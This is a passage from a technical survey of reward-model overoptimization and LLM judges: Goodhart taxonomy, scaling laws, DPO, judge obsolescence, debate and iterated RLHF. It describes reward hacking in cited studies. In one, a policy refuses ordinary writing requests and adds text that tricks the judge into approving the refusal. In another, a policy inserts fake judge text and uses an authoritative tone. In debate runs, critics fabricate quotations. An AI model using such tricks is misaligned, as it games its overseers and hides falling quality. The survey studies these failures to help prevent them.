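Suppose the noise varies as much as the true reward does. A reply that scores 4 then has a true reward of 2 on average, and one that scores 6 has a true reward of 3. The gap between the score and the true reward grows, but the higher-scoring reply is still better on average. Noise of this kind would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but never fall. Since the gold reward did fall, either the noise was of a different kind, such as the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, or something other than noise contributed.

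Gao and colleagues think that most of the β term comes from extremal Goodhart, meaning errors that arise when optimisation moves the replies outside the reward model's training data. They attribute the amount by which α falls below the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart.

The taxonomy has two more types. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative replies tend to be long, but padding a reply does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the scaling laws might break down for models that could.

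### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxy reward models before the gain peaked. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α hardly changed with proxy size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves the peak much further out. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises the best gain from 1.08 to 1.48.

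Training on more labeled comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved them, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

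The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same for both. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence about a policy far more capable than its scorer.

All these curves measure agreement with the gold model. If human labelers sometimes prefer replies that merely look good, training will exploit that too, but this kind of experiment cannot detect it.

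### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate scorer to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found much the same curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset.

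As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell. Under the looser constraints, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and SLiC. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policy size matters little, because in these methods the policy also acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger scorer.

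The reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. These results support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

The cause may differ from that in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the January checkpoint is equally likely to give replies A and B to a question, and one annotator prefers A while another prefers B. DPO's loss is then lowest when the new policy also makes A and B equally likely. The loss is the same whether A and B get 50% each, or 1% each with the other 98% going to a third reply that nobody has compared with anything. Rafailov and colleagues prove that under certain conditions infinitely many solutions of this kind exist. In a small artificial task, all three methods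 shifted probability towards sequences absent from the data.

A team can't find the best stopping point from the training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied preferences showed a clear relation to the win rate. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of DPO, changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

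The 2022 laws describe what happens at a given distance, but not how the safe distance depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes an answer, starting from a simple selection problem.

Suppose the true quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M replies and contains no information about the rest. The team can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M replies that suits the customer's question. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which grows very slowly with m. A KL limit imposes a similar ceiling: a policy within K nats of a starting policy that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these give

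$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to at most 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to only 4.5σ and increase the useful KL budget by about log 10, or 2.3 nats. Moving the policy beyond that budget cannot raise the limit, but it can still expose the policy to the scorer's errors. The formula does not itself imply that the gain will decline. Aouad and colleagues' proof constructs well-chosen comparisons and a scorer for which the guaranteed gain levels off.

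A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues tested values of n up to 8,192 to find where best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. Without noise in the labels, the square root of log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%.

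This is strong evidence that returns on extra labels diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, and the larger datasets simply had more prompts, so the results do not show the effect of adding comparisons to the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They only selected or reweighted samples from the original model, so every response was one that model could already write.

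### Language-model judges

Language-model judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score do better on benchmarks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether they are also safer to train against. The gold judge, an open reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, marked responses from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned smaller judges on these marks, training some to give the mark directly and others to also imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

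The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on held-out examples (100 is perfect) and how the policies' gold scores changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ends in reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Ends in reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Ends in reward hacking |
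| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict the outcome. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet it led to reward hacking. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. None of them prevented the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

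The gold scores of the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these policies, they found it refusing ordinary writing requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. All of the roughly 100 examples they inspected used this strategy. The strategy still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it. It also worked on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model on about 90% of creative-writing prompts.

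This looks like the adversarial effect that was missing from the 2022 experiments. The policy did not need to plan or to be more capable than the judge, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Exploits that worked on these small judges would then also work on the larger gold judge, whereas the gold judge could detect exploits of the other judges. A chart of proxy and gold scores would have shown complete success, and only reading the outputs revealed the problem.

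### Which errors training finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and the policy won't exploit them all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness the policy would exploit first. Their judges checked each answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer. The exploits were 14 known types of answer that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept as correct.

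An exploit can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. They multiply how often the starting policy writes each type of answer by how often the judge accepts it and by the number of responses in a step.

Suppose the support assistant writes 10,000 replies a week. If 1% of them offer an unwanted voucher and the judge approves half of those, the assistant earns a reward for this flaw 50 times a week. If one reply in a million has a worse flaw that the judge always approves, the assistant earns a reward for that flaw about once every two years. Someone auditing only the judge would rank the second flaw higher, but training will almost certainly reinforce the first one sooner.

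The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrote only 19 such answers by itself in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its fine-tuning data at different rates. They ran 36 main experiments with seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The first exploit was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 cases, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. Exploitation began after the policy had received a few hundred rewards for the exploit, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took.

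A judge's ordinary accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy learned to exploit the first in all three runs and the second in only one.

The policy learned exploits only on hard problems. GRPO compares answers with each other, so when nearly all of them are wrong, it reinforces an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. A support team should therefore expect exploits first on the questions that its assistant usually gets wrong.

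In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading exploit by rule, but this delayed the first takeover by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other, and a different exploit took over instead. Exposure also doesn't reliably predict what happens after the first takeover, because an exploit that the judge accepts more often can later replace the first. The evidence comes from one small policy, planted exploits and mathematics problems, so it may not carry over to open-ended chat. The method also requires a list of flaws to check, so it would miss a strategy like the false refusals until someone had seen it.

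### Remedies that leave the scorer fixed

One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that each score every reply. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, or penalizing disagreement by subtracting the variance of the scores, multiplied by a coefficient λ, from the average.

Suppose three reward models score the unwanted voucher 5, 3 and 0.5, and the useful reply with the refund date 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The voucher still has the higher average, 2.8 to 1.0, because one or two large errors are enough to raise it. The refund reply has the higher minimum, 0.8 to 0.5. It also ranks higher under the penalty for disagreement, but only if λ is above about 0.55.

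Both pessimistic rules thus depend on a condition that the team can't check from the scores. Taking the lowest score works if at least one model does not overrate the reply and the team has first put the models on a common scale, which Gao and colleagues did by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Penalizing disagreement works if λ is well chosen and the models disagree where they are wrong. If all three models gave the voucher a 5, no rule for combining their scores would help.

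Scorers share errors often enough to limit the benefit of combining them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it, partly because their members made the same mistakes. It also reports that when several language-model judges doubt the same kind of answer, a jury made from them does too, and the trained model learns to refuse.

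Compute also limits ensembles, since each member has to score every reply. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single network with three separate output layers, which needs less compute. Judged by a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters, it did about as well as three full reward models, and both did better than a single one. But the output layers all miss whatever their shared network fails to represent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate models.

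Pessimism also has a drawback when the reward models are right. They tend to disagree about unfamiliar replies, including good ones, so the assistant may never learn a better way to handle a complaint because too few labelled examples resemble it. According to theory cited by Aouad and colleagues, a policy trained on pessimistic scores can succeed where one trained on ordinary scores fails, provided the labelled data cover the good replies.

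Early stopping needs no extra reward models in training, but the team has to know roughly where the peak is. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping at half or twice the right KL loses less than a fifth of the gain. Finding the peak is still hard, because its position depends on α and β, which a team can fit only by measuring the true reward at several distances. A team can't reuse a KL budget from another project, because the right budget changes with the training method, the scorer's size and the number of labels. Once a team has a budget, it can use the square-root law to estimate how much to extend it after collecting more labels.

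A common substitute for the true reward is a second reward model that the policy is never trained against. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each part. They optimised the policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This check is easy to run, but two models trained on halves of the same data will share many errors, so the warning will come late or not at all. With the false refusals, even a much larger judge kept giving higher scores as the policy got worse. The support team therefore has to include people's ratings of current replies in its stopping rule, and collect them often enough to notice a fall in quality before training goes far past the peak.

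## When the policy becomes more capable than its judge

In January, the support team's judge mostly had to separate useful replies from useless ones. By autumn, the assistant rarely writes a useless reply, and the remaining faults are small, such as one wrong date in a long, otherwise correct answer about a disputed charge. The judge's weights haven't changed, but its task is now harder.

### Two ways a judge becomes obsolete

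A frozen judge may make more mistakes as the replies get better. A weak assistant's mistakes are often obvious, but a stronger assistant may cite the right rule, set out the right steps and still make one mistake. If the judge misses it and prefers that reply to a correct one, training makes the mistake more common.

A judge may also rate everything alike. Suppose the assistant writes eight replies to the same customer and the judge gives each one 10 out of 10, although an experienced member of staff would send only two of them. GRPO, which learns by comparing replies to the same prompt, converts each mark $r_i$ into an advantage,

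$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average mark in the group and s is the standard deviation. Replies with positive advantages become more likely. Here every mark equals the average, so all eight advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.)

Groups in which all eight replies pass become common as the judge approves more replies. If each reply independently has a 68% chance of passing, all eight pass in 5% of groups. That share rises to 43% at a 90% pass rate and 92% at 99%.

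Almost equal scores can do more harm than equal ones. If one reply scores 9.9 and the other seven score 10, the advantages are −2.65 for the first and +0.38 for the rest. They would be the same if the first reply had scored 2, because dividing by s removes the size of the difference. Once the judge's scores no longer reflect real differences between replies, random variation in them affects training as much as a serious fault did earlier.

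Eight full marks may also mean that all eight replies are excellent. The team can't tell from the scores, so it has to ask staff to rank the replies in a few of these groups. If the staff see no difference either, the questions have become too easy and the judge is not the problem.

### Judges that meet stronger models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses on better answers. They sorted nine open language models by how often a single attempt solved a problem from DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Models in the weak group, which included Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Those in the strong group, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer, so the weak group stands in for current models and the strong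 group for future ones.

They then fine-tuned three models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Each judge read two solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. Both solutions came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by learning to prefer one model's style. GPT-4o supplied sample verdicts with explanations. The three training recipes were imitating the correct verdicts, applying DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, and combining the two. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution in both orders of presentation.

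The table gives the ranges in percentage points, for questions that were not in the judges' training data. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, and only the two Mistral-family judges were tested on it.

| | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on strong models' answers, judges trained on weak models' answers | 0.9 to 6.2 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Loss on strong models' answers, same judges before any training | 2.7 to 4.7 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
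| Gain on strong models' answers from retraining on such answers | 0.3 to 7.6 | 1.3 to 4.4 |

Every judge did worse on the strong models' answers. Outdated training cannot fully explain this, because on the mathematics problems the untrained judges lost 3.5 points on average, almost as much as the 3.6 lost by the trained ones. A strong model's mistakes seem to be harder to spot, regardless of what the judge was trained on.

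The gains from retraining are better evidence that judges go out of date. Retraining on strong models' answers helped every judge with those answers. On weak models' answers, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Retraining therefore taught the judges something specific to the newer answers. (A later section compares ways of refreshing a judge.)

New questions hurt the judges' performance slightly more than stronger answers did. On DeepScaleR, judges trained on weak models' answers did 4.6 points worse on average on unseen questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on. If a support team launches new products, customers' new questions may degrade its judge's performance faster than improvements in the assistant's replies do.

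These losses are modest, but two features of the experiment may make them smaller than a team would see in practice. None of the nine models had trained against the judges, so training had not selected their wrong answers for high scores. Every pair also contained exactly one correct solution, so the test could not show a judge giving top marks to answers of different quality.

### Advice that no longer helps

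A critic that writes feedback can go out of date even when the scoring is sound. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on online shopping, household chores described in text, simulated science experiments and questions that require searching. The environment scored each attempt. A critic then read the attempt and its score and wrote one or two suggestions before the agent tried again. In the full method, the critic trained alongside the agent and earned reward when its suggestions raised the score.

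One experiment tested whether the critic had to keep learning by freezing it and leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows the results for an agent with 4 billion parameters.

| Task | No critic | Critic that keeps learning | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Household chores | 87.5 | 91.3 | 85.8 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 82.9 | 68.6 |
| Search | 33.3 | 47.3 | 40.3 |

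Freezing the critic lowered the agent's scores by 5.5 to 14.3 points. On science experiments and household chores, the agent did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. A 7-billion-parameter agent lost 1.3 to 13.4 points, and it did worse with the frozen critic than with none only on science experiments.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in how the agent fails. They had another model diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and the common causes shifted in all four environments. The critic that kept learning changed its advice to match. In the shopping task, general guidance fell from 62% of its comments early in training to 9% late in training, while comments that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Once an agent reads the product page before buying, advice to do so no longer helps, and the critic has to point out specific mistakes,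 such as picking the wrong size.

However, the frozen critic seems to have been the untrained starting model, so the experiment mixes the effect of outdated advice with the effect of never training the critic. Freezing a critic halfway through training would separate the two. The shopping run gives some support to outdated advice as the explanation, because the agent with the frozen critic did well early and fell behind only later.

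### The capability gap and the judge's own quality

If the assistant keeps improving, the team needs to know whether its lead over the judge makes the judge unsafe. On one account, a policy exploits its judge faster as it becomes more capable relative to the judge. A judge that is safe with this year's assistant would then be unsafe with next year's, even if nothing else changed. On the other account, the risk depends on the judge's absolute quality, so one good judge could serve several generations of assistant.

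Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the success of oversight as a function of the gap in Elo ratings between overseer and overseen, with a separate rating for each task. Under the ordinary Elo formula, a player who trails by D points has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}},$$

which is 50% when the players are level and 9% at a gap of 400 points. In such a model, only the gap counts.

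Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy that overtook its judge. The policy, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Flash Lite served as a frozen judge with no answer key. The judge solved about 66% of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and peaked at about 73%, and then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

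The policy had learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. It called problems flawed, used an authoritative tone and inserted text made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such fake judge text. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it faster. The change made the judge worse in absolute terms and also widened the gap between it and the policy, so the result is consistent with the gap account but doesn't isolate the gap as the cause. A single training run can't isolate it either, because as the policy pulls ahead, it has also had more steps in which to find the judge's weaknesses.

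*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) therefore paired policies and judges of different sizes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and had to reply yes or no immediately. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured yes. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty.

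The table covers 150 training steps of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The second column gives each judge's initial AUC, the chance that it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows how much of its initial ability to reject wrong answers each judge had lost late in training. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 judge rejected 55% of wrong answers at the start and about 1% at the end, a loss of about 98%.

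| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers the judge accepts | Policy's accuracy | Rejecting power lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
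| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |

Even the smallest of these judges had about three times as many parameters as the policy. Yet a policy that could solve only a third of the problems learned to make the weakest judges accept nearly all its wrong answers. The support team therefore shouldn't assume that its judge is safe just because it is still more capable than the assistant.

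Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, whereas it had not improved detectably under any judge. The smaller policy hardly improved even with correct answers, so the flat result under the 7-billion-parameter judge may reflect how little that policy could learn in so few steps. That limit does not explain the fall to 9% under the weakest Qwen2.5 judge.

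Someone reading an ordinary training log could have missed the problem. After 50 steps under the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's sampled answers had risen 23 points. The accuracy of its most likely answer had risen only 3.5 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The policy had mostly stopped sampling its less likely answers, without learning to solve more problems.

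To test the gap account, Wang compared two pairings of judge and policy, chosen in advance. The judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the policy in the first pairing (3 billion against 0.5 billion) and 4.9 times as many in the second (7 billion against 1.5 billion). If the gap account were right, the first judge should have kept its rejecting power at least as long as the second, because its size advantage was larger. Instead, it lost 30% of that power after about 17 steps, while the second judge took about 45. Another comparison, also chosen in advance, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 14 steps against 23.

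Over all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC lost less of their rejecting power, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was −0.30, which is compatible with no relationship. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Twelve pairings are too few to show that the judge's quality predicts better than the gap does, even for depth. The experiment didn't confirm the gap account, but it didn't rule it out either.

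The experiment's greatest weakness is that it barely tests the situation the gap account describes. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. That judge lost the first 30% of its rejecting power in 18 steps, compared with 17 for a Qwen2.5 judge of the policy's size, and both ended up accepting nearly everything. But the small judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%, so the judge was only slightly weaker. It also came from a newer model family. The models were all very small, the problems were easy arithmetic, and none of the judges could write out reasoning.

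Other research is divided. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, although Wang notes that they also mentioned unpublished results to the contrary. In a 2025 manuscript on creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that the size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy. But Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change past a certain level of ability. Wang tested two policy sizes and could easily have missed such a threshold.

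Better judges help, at least within a model family, since the larger judge lost less of its power to reject in all three of Wang's families. Size is a poor guide across families, though, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 37% and 85% of that power. Accuracy may not be enough either. Wang cites Huang and colleagues, who found that more accurate mathematics verifiers were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning. We don't yet know whether a growing capability gap between policy and judge adds a danger of its own, because nobody has varied the gap while holding the judge's quality fixed in the range where the policy is far ahead.

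Kenton and colleagues offer one reason why exploitation can outpace real learning, whatever the capability gap between policy and judge. When they cut the training data to a fifth, performance on new problems fell much more for a policy that learned from correct answers than for one that learned to satisfy the judge. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on nearly any problem, while a mathematical technique helps only with some.

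### How many human labels a weaker judge can save

A team can use a judge for measurement as well as training, for example to estimate what share of the assistant's replies are correct. Human labels are reliable but cost much more than the judge's marks, which are biased. The usual compromise is to have the judge mark a very large sample, have people label a small part of it, and use their labels to correct the judge's bias.

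Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows why. With the best correction and an unlimited supply of judge marks, the number of labels needed for a given precision shrinks by the factor

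$$1-\rho^2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Say the assistant is right in 90% of replies and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. That sounds useful, but a judge that approved every reply would be right 90% of the time too. Its verdicts would never vary, so ρ would be zero and the team would save nothing.

For a judge with this accuracy, the best case is that it rejects every wrong reply and also rejects some good ones, equal to 10% of the total. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the team needs 556 labels where it would have needed 1,000 without the judge. In general, if the assistant and the judge are both right with probability b, and b is above one half, the most that ρ² can be is

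$$\frac{2b-1}{2b}.$$

This is 0.29 when b is 70%, 0.44 at 90% and 0.49 at 99%. It gets closer and closer to one half but never reaches it. (The calculation leaves out judges that are wrong so reliably that the team could reverse their verdicts.)

A judge that is more accurate than the assistant can save far more labels. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the judge 98%, with the judge's errors split evenly between good and bad replies, the team needs only about 210 labels.

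The judge therefore has to become more accurate as the assistant does. When the assistant was right 70% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy could be very informative. Once the assistant is right 95% of the time, that judge is less accurate than one that approves every answer. The team would then need at least half as many labels as it would with no judge, and more in practice, because judges' errors rarely fall in the pattern that would save the most labels.

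The theorem concerns measuring a model's accuracy and does not show that a weaker judge is useless for training. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66% of the problems, and the policy trained with it improved to 73%. The theorem does rule out an easy way to tell when that improvement has stopped.

### Checking an answer and producing one

The standard reply to these worries is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking them only requires multiplying them together. In customer support, working out why a payment failed may require a long search through records, but confirming the explanation requires only a look at the right one. If judging is like this, a judge could supervise a policy that is much better than it at solving problems.

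Singh and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Mistral Small 24B solved 42% of the DeepScaleR problems in a single attempt. After judge training that included DPO, it picked the correct solution in both orders for 65% to 71% of pairs on unseen questions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because choosing between two solutions is easier than writing one and the test left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. A judge that always favoured the longer solution would score about 50% if length were unrelated to correctness. The trained judge did clearly better than that on problems it often could not have solved.

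The same model before training scored only 38% to 41%, and the two smaller models scored lower. Their choices changed with the order of the solutions, which partly explains the low scores. Singh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models struggled to tell their own correct responses from their incorrect ones. A model that can't reliably solve a problem may therefore have some of the ability needed to check a solution, but may need training with correct verdicts to use it. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues rewarded their policy for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but only with the help of an answer key.

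A judge can also miss an easily checked error if it doesn't do the check. In one of Wang's examples, a problem asked how many pictures three children drew. The policy correctly worked out the three numbers as 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted the answer. It surely could have added the numbers, but the experiment required it to answer yes or no immediately. Wang found such slips in roughly a quarter of the examined answers that fooled the judge, at about the same rate for weak and strong judges.

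How the judge's question is posed can also make checking a solution as hard as solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge whether the final answer was right. A solution with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer by luck, so a judge that finds a mistake may have to work out the answer itself. Only having to find a faulty step would be easier. The support team has the same choice. With a few comparisons, its judge can check whether every date in a reply matches the order record, but it would have to work out how to settle the dispute before it could decide whether the reply did so in the best way.

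Kenton and colleagues tried to make checking easier without changing the judge. In their version of debate, the policy also plays a critic that reads the solution and argues that it is wrong, and the frozen judge sees both before it decides. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's. As the policy gets better at mathematics, the judge gets help from a better critic. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% for a policy trained on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than a higher peak to a team that has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training. The difference between the peaks is small, and the researchers overstate how certain it is because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

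The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the judge could not reason, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose under debate, but exploitation of the judge got worse.

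Mathematics is a favourable test for debate because a critic can point to a line that is plainly false. A critic of customer support replies can likewise point to a refund date that contradicts the order record, but it has no such evidence when the question is whether an apology was warm enough. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones in tasks like that.

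## Updating the judge along with the policy

By autumn, the support team's frozen reward model overrates replies that offer unwanted vouchers, and it was never trained on replies about the new products. The team could retrain it on people's judgments of the assistant's current replies. This would correct errors that the assistant has learned to exploit, but the standard would then change along with the policy.

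### The theoretical case for revision

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) argue that people should be able to revise a proxy reward over time. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. They prove that the state that maximises such a proxy has every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy indefinitely makes the true utility arbitrarily low.

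Suppose a support reply has room for ten units of content, divided between accuracy a and warmth w, and its true quality is ln a + ln w. The reward model scores only accuracy. The assistant starts with two units of accuracy and eight of warmth, for a quality of 2.77. Training raises quality to 3.22, when accuracy and warmth are equal. Quality is back to 2.77 when accuracy reaches eight units, and it keeps falling without limit as warmth approaches zero.

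Suppose each round of training moves one unit, and after each round the team asks its staff which attribute the replies need more of and rewards that one. The assistant reaches the even split after three rounds and then stays within one unit of it, so quality never drops below 3.18 again. If the team checks only every four rounds, the assistant swings between two and six units of accuracy, and quality keeps falling back to where it started. The schedule matters as much as the decision to revise, and both schedules assume the staff can tell which attribute is lacking.

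The paper also considers a proxy that refers to the whole state, so that the agent can leave the unmentioned attributes as they are. This resembles a penalty for moving away from a reference model and has a similar drawback. In this example, holding warmth at eight units would prevent any improvement in accuracy.

### Sampling, labelling and retraining

Teams usually revise a reward model in a loop. The current policy generates two replies to each prompt in a batch, people choose the better reply in each pair, and the team trains a new reward model on those choices. The team then optimises the policy against the new reward model and repeats the process.

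As in the Atari experiments, the loop can correct an error that the policy exploits, because exploiting the error makes it common enough to appear in the labels. But the correction comes late, because the policy has to learn the bad behavior before the labels show it clearly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this loop prevents overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the people who would compare responses. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was so small that a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points,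 so preventing overoptimization depended almost entirely on the reward model. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold reward even at such distances. The best reward models learned from the combined labels of all rounds. Using only the latest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also helped, but less.

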